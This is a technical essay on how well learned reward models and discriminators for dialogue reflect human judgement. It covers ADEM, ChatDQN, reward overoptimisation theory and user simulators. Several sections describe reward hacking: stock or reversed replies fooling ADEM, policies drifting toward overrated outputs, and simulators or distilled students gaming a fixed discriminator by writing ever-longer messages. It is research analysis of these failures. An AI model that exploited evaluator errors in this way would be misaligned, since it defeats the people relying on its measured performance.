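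Adding up the scores of individual replies may itself be a limitation. For *What is wrong with you?* (2022), annotators rated each chatbot reply in DSTC9 conversations from 0 to 2. A conversation's average score correlated at 0.45 with the overall rating a different person had given it. Noise in the ratings must be part of the reason the correlation wasn't higher. But people probably don't judge a conversation just by adding up their opinions of its replies, though the 2018 label assumes they do.

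### ADEM and the replies it liked best

Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, trained a metric called ADEM on human ratings. They collected 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations from two retrieval systems, a neural generator and people, with one rating for each reply. The correlation between ADEM's scores and the ratings of new replies was 0.44. When they averaged the scores and ratings for each of the four sources, the correlation was 0.95.

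Lowe et al. also tested whether ADEM could score replies from a source it had not seen. They left each source out of training in turn and measured how well ADEM's scores correlated with people's ratings, both on the whole test set and on that source's replies alone.

| Source left out of training | All test replies | Only that source's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval by word matching (TF-IDF) | 0.41 | 0.20 |
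| Retrieval by neural network (Dual Encoder) | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Neural generator (HRED) | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| People | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The last column is close to the analysis missing from the 2019 study. The same trained models lost at least half of their correlation when differences between sources could no longer raise it. Part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar source, and the exact values are uncertain because each group has about 150 replies. The test is still realistic, because an agent in training also produces replies that its reward model was not trained on.

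ADEM turned out to be easy to fool. It represents the conversation, the real human reply and the candidate reply by vectors $c$, $r$ and $\hat{r}$, and computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{c^\top M \hat{r} + r^\top N \hat{r} - \alpha}{\beta},$$

where training sets the matrices $M$ and $N$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Within one conversation, $c$ and $r$ are fixed, so the score is a linear function of $\hat{r}$. It rises steadily as the candidate's vector moves in one particular direction, whether or not the reply makes sense.

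Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, tested ADEM on Twitter conversations whose real replies people had rated 4 or more out of 5. ADEM gave these replies an average of 2.75, with a standard deviation of only 0.34. Reversing the order of the words left the average at 2.75. Repeating the conversation back scored 3.03, and the stock reply "fantastic! how are you?" scored higher than the real reply 87% of the time.

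A search of 470,000 tweets for the replies with the highest ADEM scores found replies that human annotators rated 1.9 out of 5 on average. This happened even though ADEM's scores had a correlation of 0.44 with human ratings on ordinary replies. An agent that learns from a reward also searches for high-scoring replies, so it could find similarly poor ones.

### Ranking systems and ranking replies

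*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) compares 23 metrics on ten sets of rated conversations. It measures agreement with people in two ways. Reply-level agreement treats each reply as one data point. System-level agreement averages the metric's scores and people's ratings over all of a chatbot's replies, so each chatbot is one data point.

The table shows some of their results. ConvAI2 is a version of Persona-Chat, and its chatbots were stronger than those in the set labelled Persona-Chat. For DSTC9, the reply-level column refers to whole dialogues.

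| Metric | Conversations | Reply level | System level | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUBER | Persona-Chat | 0.13 | 0.997 | 4 |
| RUBER | ConvAI2 | −0.03 | −0.46 | 4 |
| DEB | ConvAI2 | 0.43 | 0.995 | 4 |
| DynaEval | ConvAI2 | 0.14 | −0.996 | 4 |
| FlowScore | DSTC9 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 20 |

RUBER ranked the four weaker chatbots almost perfectly, even though it was nearly useless on their individual replies. The formula for pooled correlations shows how this can happen. Suppose that differences between chatbots account for 13% of the variance in both scores and ratings, that the chatbots' average scores correlate perfectly with their average ratings, and that scores and ratings are uncorrelated among replies from the same chatbot. The reply-level correlation is then 0.13 and the system-level correlation is 1. Averaging removes the metric's errors on single replies, as Yeh and colleagues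 also suggest.

System-level correlations are unreliable when they cover few chatbots. DynaEval's correlation of −0.996 comes from only four chatbots, so it is weak evidence that DynaEval ranks chatbots backwards. Two of the ten datasets contain only two chatbots, so the correlation there can only be 1 or −1. FlowScore's correlation of 0.91 is much stronger evidence because it covers 20 chatbots.

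A metric's results also depend on the conversations it learned from. MAUDE, which also learns to tell real replies from random ones, was trained on Persona-Chat, like the 2018 predictor. Its reply-level correlation was about 0.35 on both sets in the table that derive from Persona-Chat, but between −0.04 and 0.04 on three sets built from Topical-Chat, DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues. It did somewhat better on some other sets, such as Twitter conversations, where the correlation was 0.20. A predictor trained on scrambled Persona-Chat might do just as badly on conversations from other sources.

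System-level agreement is useful to a developer deciding which of two chatbots to release, but a learning agent needs agreement on single replies, because it has to choose what to say next. If a reward gave every possible reply to a message the same high score, it could be right that the agent is good on average, but the agent couldn't learn from it which reply to choose. Even a correlation over one agent's replies only approximates what the agent needs. It would be better to have people rank several replies to the same message and check the reward against their ranking.

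### Ratings from real users

Judges who read a transcript of a conversation may not want the same things as the people who took part in it. In *Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Real Conversations*, Conforto-López, Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026) used 13,000 spoken conversations between Alexa users and a chatbot from a 2023 competition. Users could rate the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end of a conversation. The team trained several models to predict these ratings and tested them on about 1,300 conversations they had set aside.

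| Model | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|
| Small language model, prompted | 0.23 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on ratings | 0.26 |
| Conversation length and six yes-or-no signs | 0.31 |
| Panel of Experts, fine-tuned on ratings | 0.33 |
| The last three combined | 0.40 |

All the conversations come from one chatbot, so differences between systems can't inflate these within-agent correlations. Each conversation has only one rating, which limits how high any correlation could be. The language model has 7 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, and it mostly answered 2 or 3, so the table doesn't show how well a strong language model could do.

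Panel of Experts is an older metric trained on five public dialogue datasets. Before Conforto-López and colleagues fine-tuned it on users' ratings, its scores had a correlation of about −0.05 with those ratings, so training on other people's conversations had not made it able to predict what these users wanted.

The six signs, which a language model looks for in each conversation, did nearly as well as the fine-tuned metric. They include anger, confusion, corrections and repetition without progress. Several depend on how the user reacts to the chatbot. A predictor trained on scrambled dialogues can't learn from such reactions, because in those dialogues one speaker never gets annoyed when the other's replies make no sense.

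## What agents trained on the scrambled-dialogue reward learned

Two of the chatbots that the 15 judges rated, Single Agent and Ensemble, had learned by reinforcement to pick the real human reply from a list. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues call these agents ChatDQN, after the deep Q-network (DQN) method they learn with. The agents became good at this task on their training conversations, but on new conversations they did only slightly better than chance, except when a reward predictor chose among 100 agents.

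### How a ChatDQN agent learns

A deep Q-network needs a fixed list of actions, but the number of possible sentences is unlimited. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues therefore grouped the training sentences into 100 clusters by their averaged word vectors and treated each cluster as one action. One cluster consists mostly of remarks about food, another of greetings, and another of remarks about dogs.

Training uses human transcripts, with the agent in B's place. Each turn goes like this:

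1. The program takes A's line from the transcript and offers the agent B's real reply together with some distractors. There were two distractors in the first study and 19 in the ensemble study.
2. A recurrent network reads the conversation so far and gives each of the 100 clusters a value.
3. The agent chooses the candidate whose cluster has the highest value. Early in training it often chooses at random instead, to try things out. If two candidates fall in the same cluster, the program picks one of them at random.
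4. The reward is +1 for the real reply and −1 for a distractor.
5. The program adds the chosen reply to the conversation, followed by A's next line from the transcript.

The value $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from choosing cluster $a$ in conversation $s$ and choosing as well as possible afterwards. After each turn, the program adjusts the network on a random batch of remembered turns to reduce $(y - Q(s,a))^2$, where

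$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s', a').$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the conversation after the turn, and $\hat{Q}$ is an older copy of the network, which the program refreshes every 10,000 steps. At the last turn of a dialogue, $y$ is $r$.

The formula allows the agent to plan ahead, but planning has little benefit in this task because A's next line and the next real reply are the same whatever the agent says. A wrong choice can lower later rewards only by making the conversation harder to follow. The best policy is therefore to pick the candidate most likely to be the real reply at every turn, which is an ordinary classification task.

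The clusters also limit what the agent can learn. It can learn that a remark about dogs is likely at this point, but not which of two remarks about dogs is better. This reduces accuracy only slightly when there are few candidates. If the clusters were equally large, an agent that always chose the right cluster would pick the real reply 99% of the time from three candidates and 91% of the time from 20.

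### The reward came from the transcript

The program had a record of which reply on the list was real, so it did not use the reward predictor in training. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues used the predictor only in the ensemble study, at test time, to decide which of the 100 agents should speak. So neither study tested whether an agent can learn well from the predictor's scores.

The transcript reward works only when the agent chooses from a list that includes the real reply. A chatbot in use has no such list. If it writes its own sentences, almost none will match the transcript, so the rule would give nearly all of them −1.

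### Three candidates

In the first study, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues trained 42 agents. Half used word vectors of 100 numbers and half used vectors of 300. Within each half, 20 agents each trained on a group of roughly 800 to 1,050 similar dialogues, and one trained on all 17,877.

An agent that picks the real reply in a share $p$ of its turns earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ per turn on average. Over a dialogue of $T$ turns it therefore earns

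$$R = T(2p - 1), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{R}{T}\right).$$

The human replies always score +1, so their average reward gives $T$. The table converts the average rewards into shares of correct choices.

| Agent | Training dialogues | New dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 7.2 (100%) | 7.6 (100%) |
| Average ChatDQN agent, 300 numbers | 3.7 (76%) | −1.3 (41%) |
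| Average ChatDQN agent, 100 numbers | 3.3 (73%) | −1.3 (41%) |
| Trained on all dialogues, 300 numbers | −0.3 (48%) | −2.1 (36%) |
| Trained on all dialogues, 100 numbers | −1.2 (41%) | −2.0 (37%) |
| Random choice | −2.4 (33%) | −2.6 (33%) |

On new dialogues, the average agent was right 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It had mostly memorised which kind of reply came next in its training conversations. The longer word vectors helped agents memorise but made no significant difference on new dialogues.

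Cuayáhuitl and colleagues gave every agent the same 50,000 learning steps, so their comparison doesn't support their conclusion that training on more data can make an agent worse. At one turn per step, an agent with a small group of dialogues went through them seven or eight times, while an agent with the full set trained on at most 38% of its 131,431 turns. The agents with more data may have needed longer training.

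### Twenty candidates

Cuayáhuitl and colleagues report each agent's average reward and its Recall@1, the share of turns in which it picked the real reply. With 20 candidates, random guessing would give a Recall@1 of 5%. The last column is $T(2p-1)$, where $p$ is Recall@1 and $T = 7.78$.

| Agent | Real reply picked | Reported reward | $T(2p-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Bound | 100% | 7.78 | 7.78 |
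| Ensemble | 31.7% | −2.89 | −2.85 |
| Seq2Seq | 13.2% | −5.70 | −5.73 |
| Single Agent | 8.3% | −6.48 | −6.49 |
| Lower Bound | 4.6% | −7.06 | −7.06 |

The formula reproduces every reward to within 0.04. The reward is Recall@1 on a different scale, so it adds no information about how good the conversations were.

The match also suggests that Lower Bound did not work quite as described. An agent that always took its sentence from another dialogue would never be right and would score −7.78. A share of 4.6% is about what a random pick among all 20 candidates, including the real one, would give.

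Single Agent, trained by reinforcement on the full data, was hardly better than guessing. Seq2Seq, which learned by copying human replies from the same data, was right more often, and the human judges preferred it. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer this reward to copying when there is only one agent.

### What the ensemble's score owes to the predictor

For the ensemble, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues divided the training dialogues into 100 groups, averaging 179 dialogues each, and trained one agent on each group. During training, these specialists earned about −1 per dialogue (roughly 43% correct), compared with about −5.5 (roughly 13% correct) for the single agent. At test time, every specialist carried on its own version of the conversation, and the predictor chose the version with the highest predicted reward.

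Choosing the best of 100 attempts can produce a good score even if the agents have learned nothing. Suppose 100 agents each pick a reply at random from 20 candidates at every turn of an eight-turn dialogue. An agent gets 0.4 replies right on average, but the luckiest of the 100 gets about 2.5 right, or 31%. A predictor that always picked the luckiest agent would nearly match the ensemble's 31.7%.

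The real predictor makes mistakes, so the specialists probably did contribute something. Having the predictor choose among agents that pick at random would show how much, but the study doesn't report that comparison. The calculation also assumes that the predictor chooses between whole dialogues, but one passage in the paper describes a choice at every turn, which would give the predictor even more influence.

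The ensemble is still decent evidence that the predictor can identify the least damaged of several scrambled dialogues, the kind of text it was trained on.

### One overrated reply in a thousand

A predictor can be accurate on average and still make a bad reward. For example, a message might have 1,000 possible replies, with true rewards evenly spaced from −1 to 1. The predictor might score 999 of them exactly right but give 1.5 to a stock reply, "that's great, what do you do for fun?", whose true reward after this message is −1.

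This predictor is excellent by the usual measures, with a mean absolute error of 0.0025, a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward, and 99.8% of all pairs of replies ranked correctly. But if a predictor overrates the same reply after every message, an agent that maximises the predicted reward will always give that reply. Here that is the stock reply, which earns −1, the worst possible result. Picking replies at random would earn 0 on average.

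The correlation hardly registers the mistake because it counts all 1,000 replies equally. The agent's behaviour depends only on which reply scores highest.

An agent that optimises less thoroughly may never encounter the mistake. In best-of-*n* sampling, a program draws *n* replies at random and uses the one with the highest predicted reward. The table shows what happens in the example.

| Replies drawn | Chance of drawing the stock reply | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
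|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.32 | −0.27 |

The predicted reward keeps rising with more draws, but the true reward peaks at about 30 and then falls, so the predicted reward alone doesn't show where the peak is.

### The same curve in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion weights as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of replies, then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked the score the large model gave it.

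They describe the results in terms of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$, which measures how far the policy has moved from where it started. The gain in true reward follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. The formulas are fits to data, not theorems, but the first one passed a demanding test. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

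Larger reward models and more training data both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than guessing. The language model's size had little effect on the gap between the predicted and true scores. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy had the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

Random noise alone would not explain the fall. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, where the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed with mean zero. If the predicted and true rewards have correlation $\rho$, then among replies with predicted reward $\hat{x}$, the true reward averages $\rho^2 \hat{x}$. At a correlation of 0.9, the true reward rises by 0.81 points on average for each extra point of predicted reward, however high the prediction goes. Further optimisation would therefore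 bring smaller gains than predicted, but it would not lower the average true reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that errors of some other kind must be present.

A high correlation would therefore be enough if all of a predictor's errors were harmless in this way. Errors like the overrated stock reply are harmful because optimisation leads the agent towards them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation for language models, which under strong optimisation move towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

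More data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that with $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ from the starting policy, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2qM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and $q$ is the share of all replies that would be relevant to a given message. The proof assumes that the rewards of different replies are independent and normally distributed. With $q = 1$ and no limit on $K$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. In experiments over that range, the best true reward grew about as slowly as the formula predicts, although for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well.

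Scrambling can supply any number of labels without human annotation, but the theorem is about comparisons made according to the true reward. Extra scrambled dialogues train a predictor to better identify which replies came from the transcript, but they can't raise the limit on how well it captures anything people value that the constructed label leaves out.

### What a guarantee would require

Several theorems limit how much an agent can lose by maximising the wrong reward, but they all apply only with some guarantee about the replies the agent will end up giving.

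Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, turn Pearson correlation into a distance between two rewards. They first remove differences that can't affect the best policy, and then compute

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

over a chosen set of situations and actions. Their theorem concerns regret, the true return an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward. The regret is at most

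$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert_2}{1 - \gamma}\, D,$$

where $\lVert R \rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. In this formula, $K$ is a coverage constant. It must be large enough that neither reward's best policy does anything more than $K$ times as often as it occurs in the data used to compute $D$.

In the example with 1,000 replies, $D$ is only 0.07. But the best policies give a single reply every time, and that reply makes up one thousandth of the data, so $K$ is 1,000. The theorem still holds, but its bound is more than 600, which gives no protection here because true rewards run from −1 to 1 and the regret can't exceed 2 anyway.

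Laidlaw and colleagues get a more useful guarantee by limiting how far the agent moves from a starting policy. The argument is short if each conversation ends after one reply. Rescale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the starting policy's replies. Call the true reward $t$ and the proxy $z$. If their correlation is $\rho$, then

$$z = \rho\, t + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; u,$$

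where $u$ is uncorrelated with the true reward and also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A new policy $\pi$ can raise its proxy reward by raising $t$ or by raising $u$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average $u$ is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where

$$\chi^2 = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)} - 1$$

measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[t] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[z] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

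So if the agent maximises the proxy minus this penalty and the result is positive, the true reward must have improved. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* builds on the same penalty, which shrinks as the correlation rises.

If the example starts from a policy that picks all 1,000 replies equally often, always giving the stock reply puts the proxy 2.6 standard deviations above its average, but the penalty is 4.3, so the theorem gives no guarantee. If the agent instead chooses evenly among the 100 replies with the highest predicted scores, the penalty falls to 0.4. The theorem then guarantees a true reward of at least 0.67, and the agent gets 0.88. The agent still gives the bad stock reply, but only 1% of the time.

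This needs a correlation measured on the starting policy's own replies. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.9 with human ratings, but people had written every reply in that test, so that figure can't be used for a chatbot that writes its own sentences.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines distances that compare two rewards over every possible situation and action, after rescaling both to the same size. It doesn't rely on a sample because training changes the sample. If the learned reward ranks one policy at least as high as another, switching to that policy lowers the true return by at most a constant times the distance, as a share of the true return's full range. A large distance also means that some such switch causes a large loss.

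However, the constant can be large. Under one such distance, which sums squared differences, the two rewards in the example are 0.14 apart out of a maximum of 2. Under another, which uses only the largest difference, they are 2 apart. Both distances satisfy the theorem, but the danger is obvious only from the second.

In small random environments, one of these distances had a correlation of 0.86 with actual regret, compared with 0.78 for Gleave and colleagues' distance. But computing it requires the true reward, which nobody has for small talk. Even in a simulated robot task where the true reward was known, sampling error made two equivalent rewards appear 0.9 apart, while a reward and its exact opposite measured 1.7 apart.

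### A perfect ranking can teach very slowly

A reward can also fail by giving the agent too little to learn from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that the speed of policy gradient, the usual way to train language models on a reward, depends on the reward variance. This is how much the scores differ among replies the agent is likely to give.

If an agent's usual replies score 0.900, 0.901 and 0.902, it will learn slowly even if the ranking is perfect, because the scores barely differ. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of the scores to the power of $-1/3$. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also proved that training with a reward that ranks perfectly can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks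 almost every pair wrongly, as long as the second scores a good reply far above all the others. The proofs assume exact gradients and very small learning steps. The comparison between rewards also assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each reply.

Their experiments with a language model of 2.8 billion weights support the same conclusion. A separate reward model stood in for the true reward. One of the rewards tested ranked replies perfectly but gave them similar scores, and it improved the language model more slowly than several less accurate rewards. Across the rewards, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own replies. The exact figures mean little, because only a handful of rewards were tested and one was designed to demonstrate the effect. Accuracy did matter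 in longer runs, where training on the less accurate rewards levelled off sooner and could start to reduce the true reward.

A predictor trained on scrambled dialogues may give similar scores to nearly all on-topic responses, so low variance is a likely problem. A modern language model seldom strays from the topic, so it would learn little from those scores. The theorems do not cover the ChatDQN agents, because Q-learning is a different method.

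### Which mistakes matter depends on the agent

The example with 1,000 replies assumes an agent that finds the highest score wherever it is. Policy gradient mostly reinforces what the agent already says. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse this in a simplified model with one message and exact gradients. In the simplest case, each reply $y$ has an adjustable number that determines its probability, and this number changes at the rate

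$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat{r}(y) - V\big),$$

where $\hat{r}(y)$ is the predicted reward of the reply and $V$ is the agent's current average. Suppose a good reply has a probability of 1% and scores 1 point above the average. An overrated reply has a probability of 0.001% and scores 1.5 points above it. The number for the good reply initially grows about 670 times as fast, so the mistake has almost no effect early in training.

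Shang and colleagues proved that errors on sufficiently improbable replies make a negligible difference over a fixed training time. But the replies must be exponentially less probable as training gets longer, so the result offers less protection against these errors in long training runs.

An error in the reward can help if it scores a mediocre reply too low and so keeps the agent away from it. Otherwise, when that reply is much more probable than the best one, training can get stuck on it for a very long time. Scrambling scores a reply too low whenever a random reply happens to fit and still gets −1. This may be harmless if the reply is mediocre, but it does harm if the reply is the best one available.

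Shang and colleagues used the theory to design accuracy measures that give more weight to the harmful mistakes. These measures usually predicted a language model's performance after training better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

The theory gives little reassurance about stock replies, because a chatbot that has learned by copying people already gives them often. An error in scoring these replies therefore affects training from the first step.

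## Training against a fixed discriminator and against one that is retrained

The example of typing errors in DIAL suggests that retraining a discriminator can correct mistakes that a fixed one would keep. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. The user simulator trained against a fixed discriminator sounded less human than one that got no reward for sounding human.

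The simulator UserLM-2.0 plays a user of a general-purpose chatbot. To be useful for testing chatbots, it has to make its whole request and sound like a real user. Language models prompted to play a user tend to write polished messages that reveal most of the request at once. Models trained only to imitate real users sound more natural, but they often wander off topic or stop before they have asked for everything.

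### How UserLM-2.0 learns

Gul and colleagues started with 3.2 million non-toxic conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of people talking with a chatbot. They removed conversations that were not in English, used templated text or had only one user message, which left 199,249. A language model then wrote a short description of what each user wanted, such as information about losing weight and about drugs that affect weight. For the conversations used in reinforcement learning and testing, another model also listed the sub-goals, such as asking whether certain drugs cause weight gain. The simulator gets only the general description, so it can't meet the sub-goals by copying them from a list.

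The simulator is Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It first learned to reproduce the user's messages in about 168,000 conversations, then trained with reinforcement learning for 156 steps. At each step, it held eight conversations with a chatbot for each of 64 descriptions, and the update made a conversation more likely if it scored above the average of the eight for the same description.

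The discriminator is a much smaller network, with 395 million weights. It reads the description and the user's messages but not the chatbot's replies. When Gul and colleagues included the replies, the discriminator could identify every simulated conversation, because the chatbot in the simulations writes differently from the chatbots in WildChat. They retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. Half of this data came from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier in training.

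The reward for a whole conversation is

$$R = q\,(c + n + e).$$

- The quality check $q$ is 0 if the simulator copies the description, repeats an earlier message or starts writing the chatbot's part, and 1 otherwise.
- Coverage $c$ is the share of sub-goals that the user's messages express, as judged by a language model.
- Naturalness $n$ is 1 if the discriminator gives the conversation a probability above 0.5 of being real, and 0 otherwise.
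- The ending term $e$ is 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after meeting every sub-goal, −0.2 if it ends too early, and 0 if it never ends it.

A natural conversation that covers three of four sub-goals and then stops scores 0.75 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.55, while one that covers all four and ends properly scores 1.2 if the discriminator classifies it as simulated.

### A fixed discriminator did more harm than none

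In early experiments with a fixed discriminator, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. When Gul and colleagues read conversations from a later version, they found that message lengths and turn counts had settled into a narrow range that reliably scored well with the discriminator.

They tested every version on 2,000 new descriptions, with four conversations for each, and scored naturalness with three detectors:

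- The *specific* detector has the same design as the training discriminator. Gul and colleagues trained a new one for each simulator, to separate its conversations from real ones.
- The *general* detector learned from the conversations of all the simulators in the study.
- *Pangram* is a commercial detector of AI-written text. It read roughly the first 100 words of the user's messages.

The table shows each detector's average score, where 100 means certainly human. A conversation passes if at least one detector gives it 50 or more. It is valid if it also passes the quality check, covers at least 80% of the sub-goals and ends with the simulator's closing marker.

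| Training | Specific | General | Pangram | Pass | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| No naturalness reward | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed discriminator | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Language-model judge, score from 1 to 5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 13.1 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Language-model judge, choice between two | 1.0 | 4.9 | 23.1 | 24.5% | 7.0% |
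| Retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 100% | 80.2% |

Training against a fixed discriminator gave a pass rate of 11.3%, compared with 42.0% with no naturalness reward and 71.8% with a retrained discriminator. The order is the same on each of the three detectors, so it doesn't depend on how Gul and colleagues combined them. Each version appears to come from a single training run, but the differences are large enough that random variation between runs is an unlikely explanation.

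The two language-model judges did little better than the fixed discriminator. One scored conversations for naturalness. The other picked the real conversation from a pair, and was right 71% of the time when Gul and colleagues chose its prompt. Both are also fixed rewards, since neither judge is retrained on the simulator's output. Simulators trained on them eventually averaged up to 400 words per message.

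### Whether UserLM-2.0 stayed natural

Gul and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the simulator much better at its task "without sacrificing its naturalness". The rise in the pass rate from 68.2% to 71.8% supports this, but a conversation passes if it gets past any one of three detectors, and only Pangram's scores improved. The average score fell from 50.7 to 36.1 on the general detector and from 25.3 to 9.4 on the specific detector.

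UserLM-2.0's conversations averaged 9.4 on the specific detector, so at most 19% of them can have scored 50 or more on it. Most of the conversations that passed must therefore have passed one of the other detectors.

The specific score also has a useful interpretation. For an ideal detector $D^*$, the average over simulated conversations is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{sim}}}[D^*(x)] = \sum_x \frac{p_{\text{human}}(x)\,p_{\text{sim}}(x)}{p_{\text{human}}(x) + p_{\text{sim}}(x)}.$$

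This always lies between half the overlap of the two distributions and the full overlap, which is $\sum_x \min\{p_{\text{human}}(x), p_{\text{sim}}(x)\}$. A perfect simulator has an overlap of 1 and an average score of 50. If the specific detectors were ideal, the overlap with real users was between 25% and 51% before reinforcement learning and between 9% and 19% after it. The two ranges don't intersect, but the percentages are only a guide because real detectors aren't ideal.

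The specific score fell on both simple and difficult tasks, from 45 to 23 for descriptions with one sub-goal and from 10 to 5 for those with seven. Pangram's improvement came from the more complex tasks. Its average rose from 20 to 45 for seven sub-goals but slipped from 91 to 89 for one.

One of the other ablations (versions with part of the reward removed) shows how misleading the pass rate can be. The simulator trained without the coverage and ending terms had the highest pass rate in the study, 81.2%. It averaged 78.8 on Pangram, but only 15.3 on the general detector and 2.7 on the specific one, which was trained on its output and recognised it nearly every time. It still covered 89.8% of the sub-goals, probably because the training discriminator could read the description and real users nearly always pursue what the description contains. But it ended only 30% of its conversations, so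 just 19.0% were valid. Removing only the ending term gave similar results, with a pass rate of 71.0%, a specific score of 1.8 and 18.1% valid conversations.

A simulator with a low specific score can still be useful, since a detector can rely on a habit that would make no difference to the chatbot being tested. On several measures, UserLM-2.0 behaved more like real users than the copying-only version did. The share of messages that expressed none of the sub-goals fell from 18.6% to 4.3%, compared with 6.9% for real users. About a third of its messages only repeated earlier requests, almost exactly the same share as for real users. It remained wordy, though, with a median of 59 words per sub-goal, compared with 54 before reinforcement learning and 34 for real users.

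The results support the claim that training for the task makes a simulator easier to detect and that a retrained discriminator limits this effect, but not the stronger claim that naturalness was preserved. Without any naturalness reward, the specific score fell to 6.6 and the general score to 21.0. UserLM-2.0 is still the most useful simulator in the study, with 46.2% of its conversations valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 6.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol, the best of the prompted models. However, these validity figures depend on the lenient pass criterion.

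### The same contrast when one model imitates another

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". If the teacher is a commercial product, developers may see only its text output, but they can still train a discriminator to distinguish the teacher's replies from the student's. This is the same training problem as imitating human conversation, with the teacher's replies in place of human ones.

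Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. They started the discriminator as a copy of the student with an added output for the score $D$. For a teacher's reply $y_T$ and a student's reply $y_S$ to the same prompt, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_T) - D(y_S)\big),$$

and the student's reward is $D(y_S)$.

To test a fixed discriminator, Ye and colleagues took a student that had already learned to copy the teacher's replies and froze it while they trained a discriminator on its output. They then trained the student against that discriminator. After about 300 steps the student was writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's replies to the test prompts averaged 329. When they updated the discriminator along with the student, training ran for thousands of steps without this runaway growth in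 length.

The discriminator here was as large as the student, whereas Gul and colleagues' discriminator had about a twentieth of the simulator's weights. Both failed in the same way when held fixed, so small size alone can't explain the failure. Replacing the students' default discriminators with ones about twice as large slightly lowered the quality of the finished students.

Retraining the discriminator kept the growth in reply length moderate but did not prevent it. On the main test set, students with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights averaged 438, 414 and 439 tokens per reply, 20% to 36% more than before distillation. Students that had only copied the teacher averaged about 320. Ye and colleagues chose which saved version of each student to report partly by checking that its replies were of acceptable length.

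In *Cooper* (2025), a method for training models on questions with reference answers, updating the reward model during training also countered the reward hacking that often occurs with a fixed one.

### Why retraining helps

A fixed discriminator compares human text with text from the starting policy, but after a few dozen training steps the current policy may no longer resemble the starting one.

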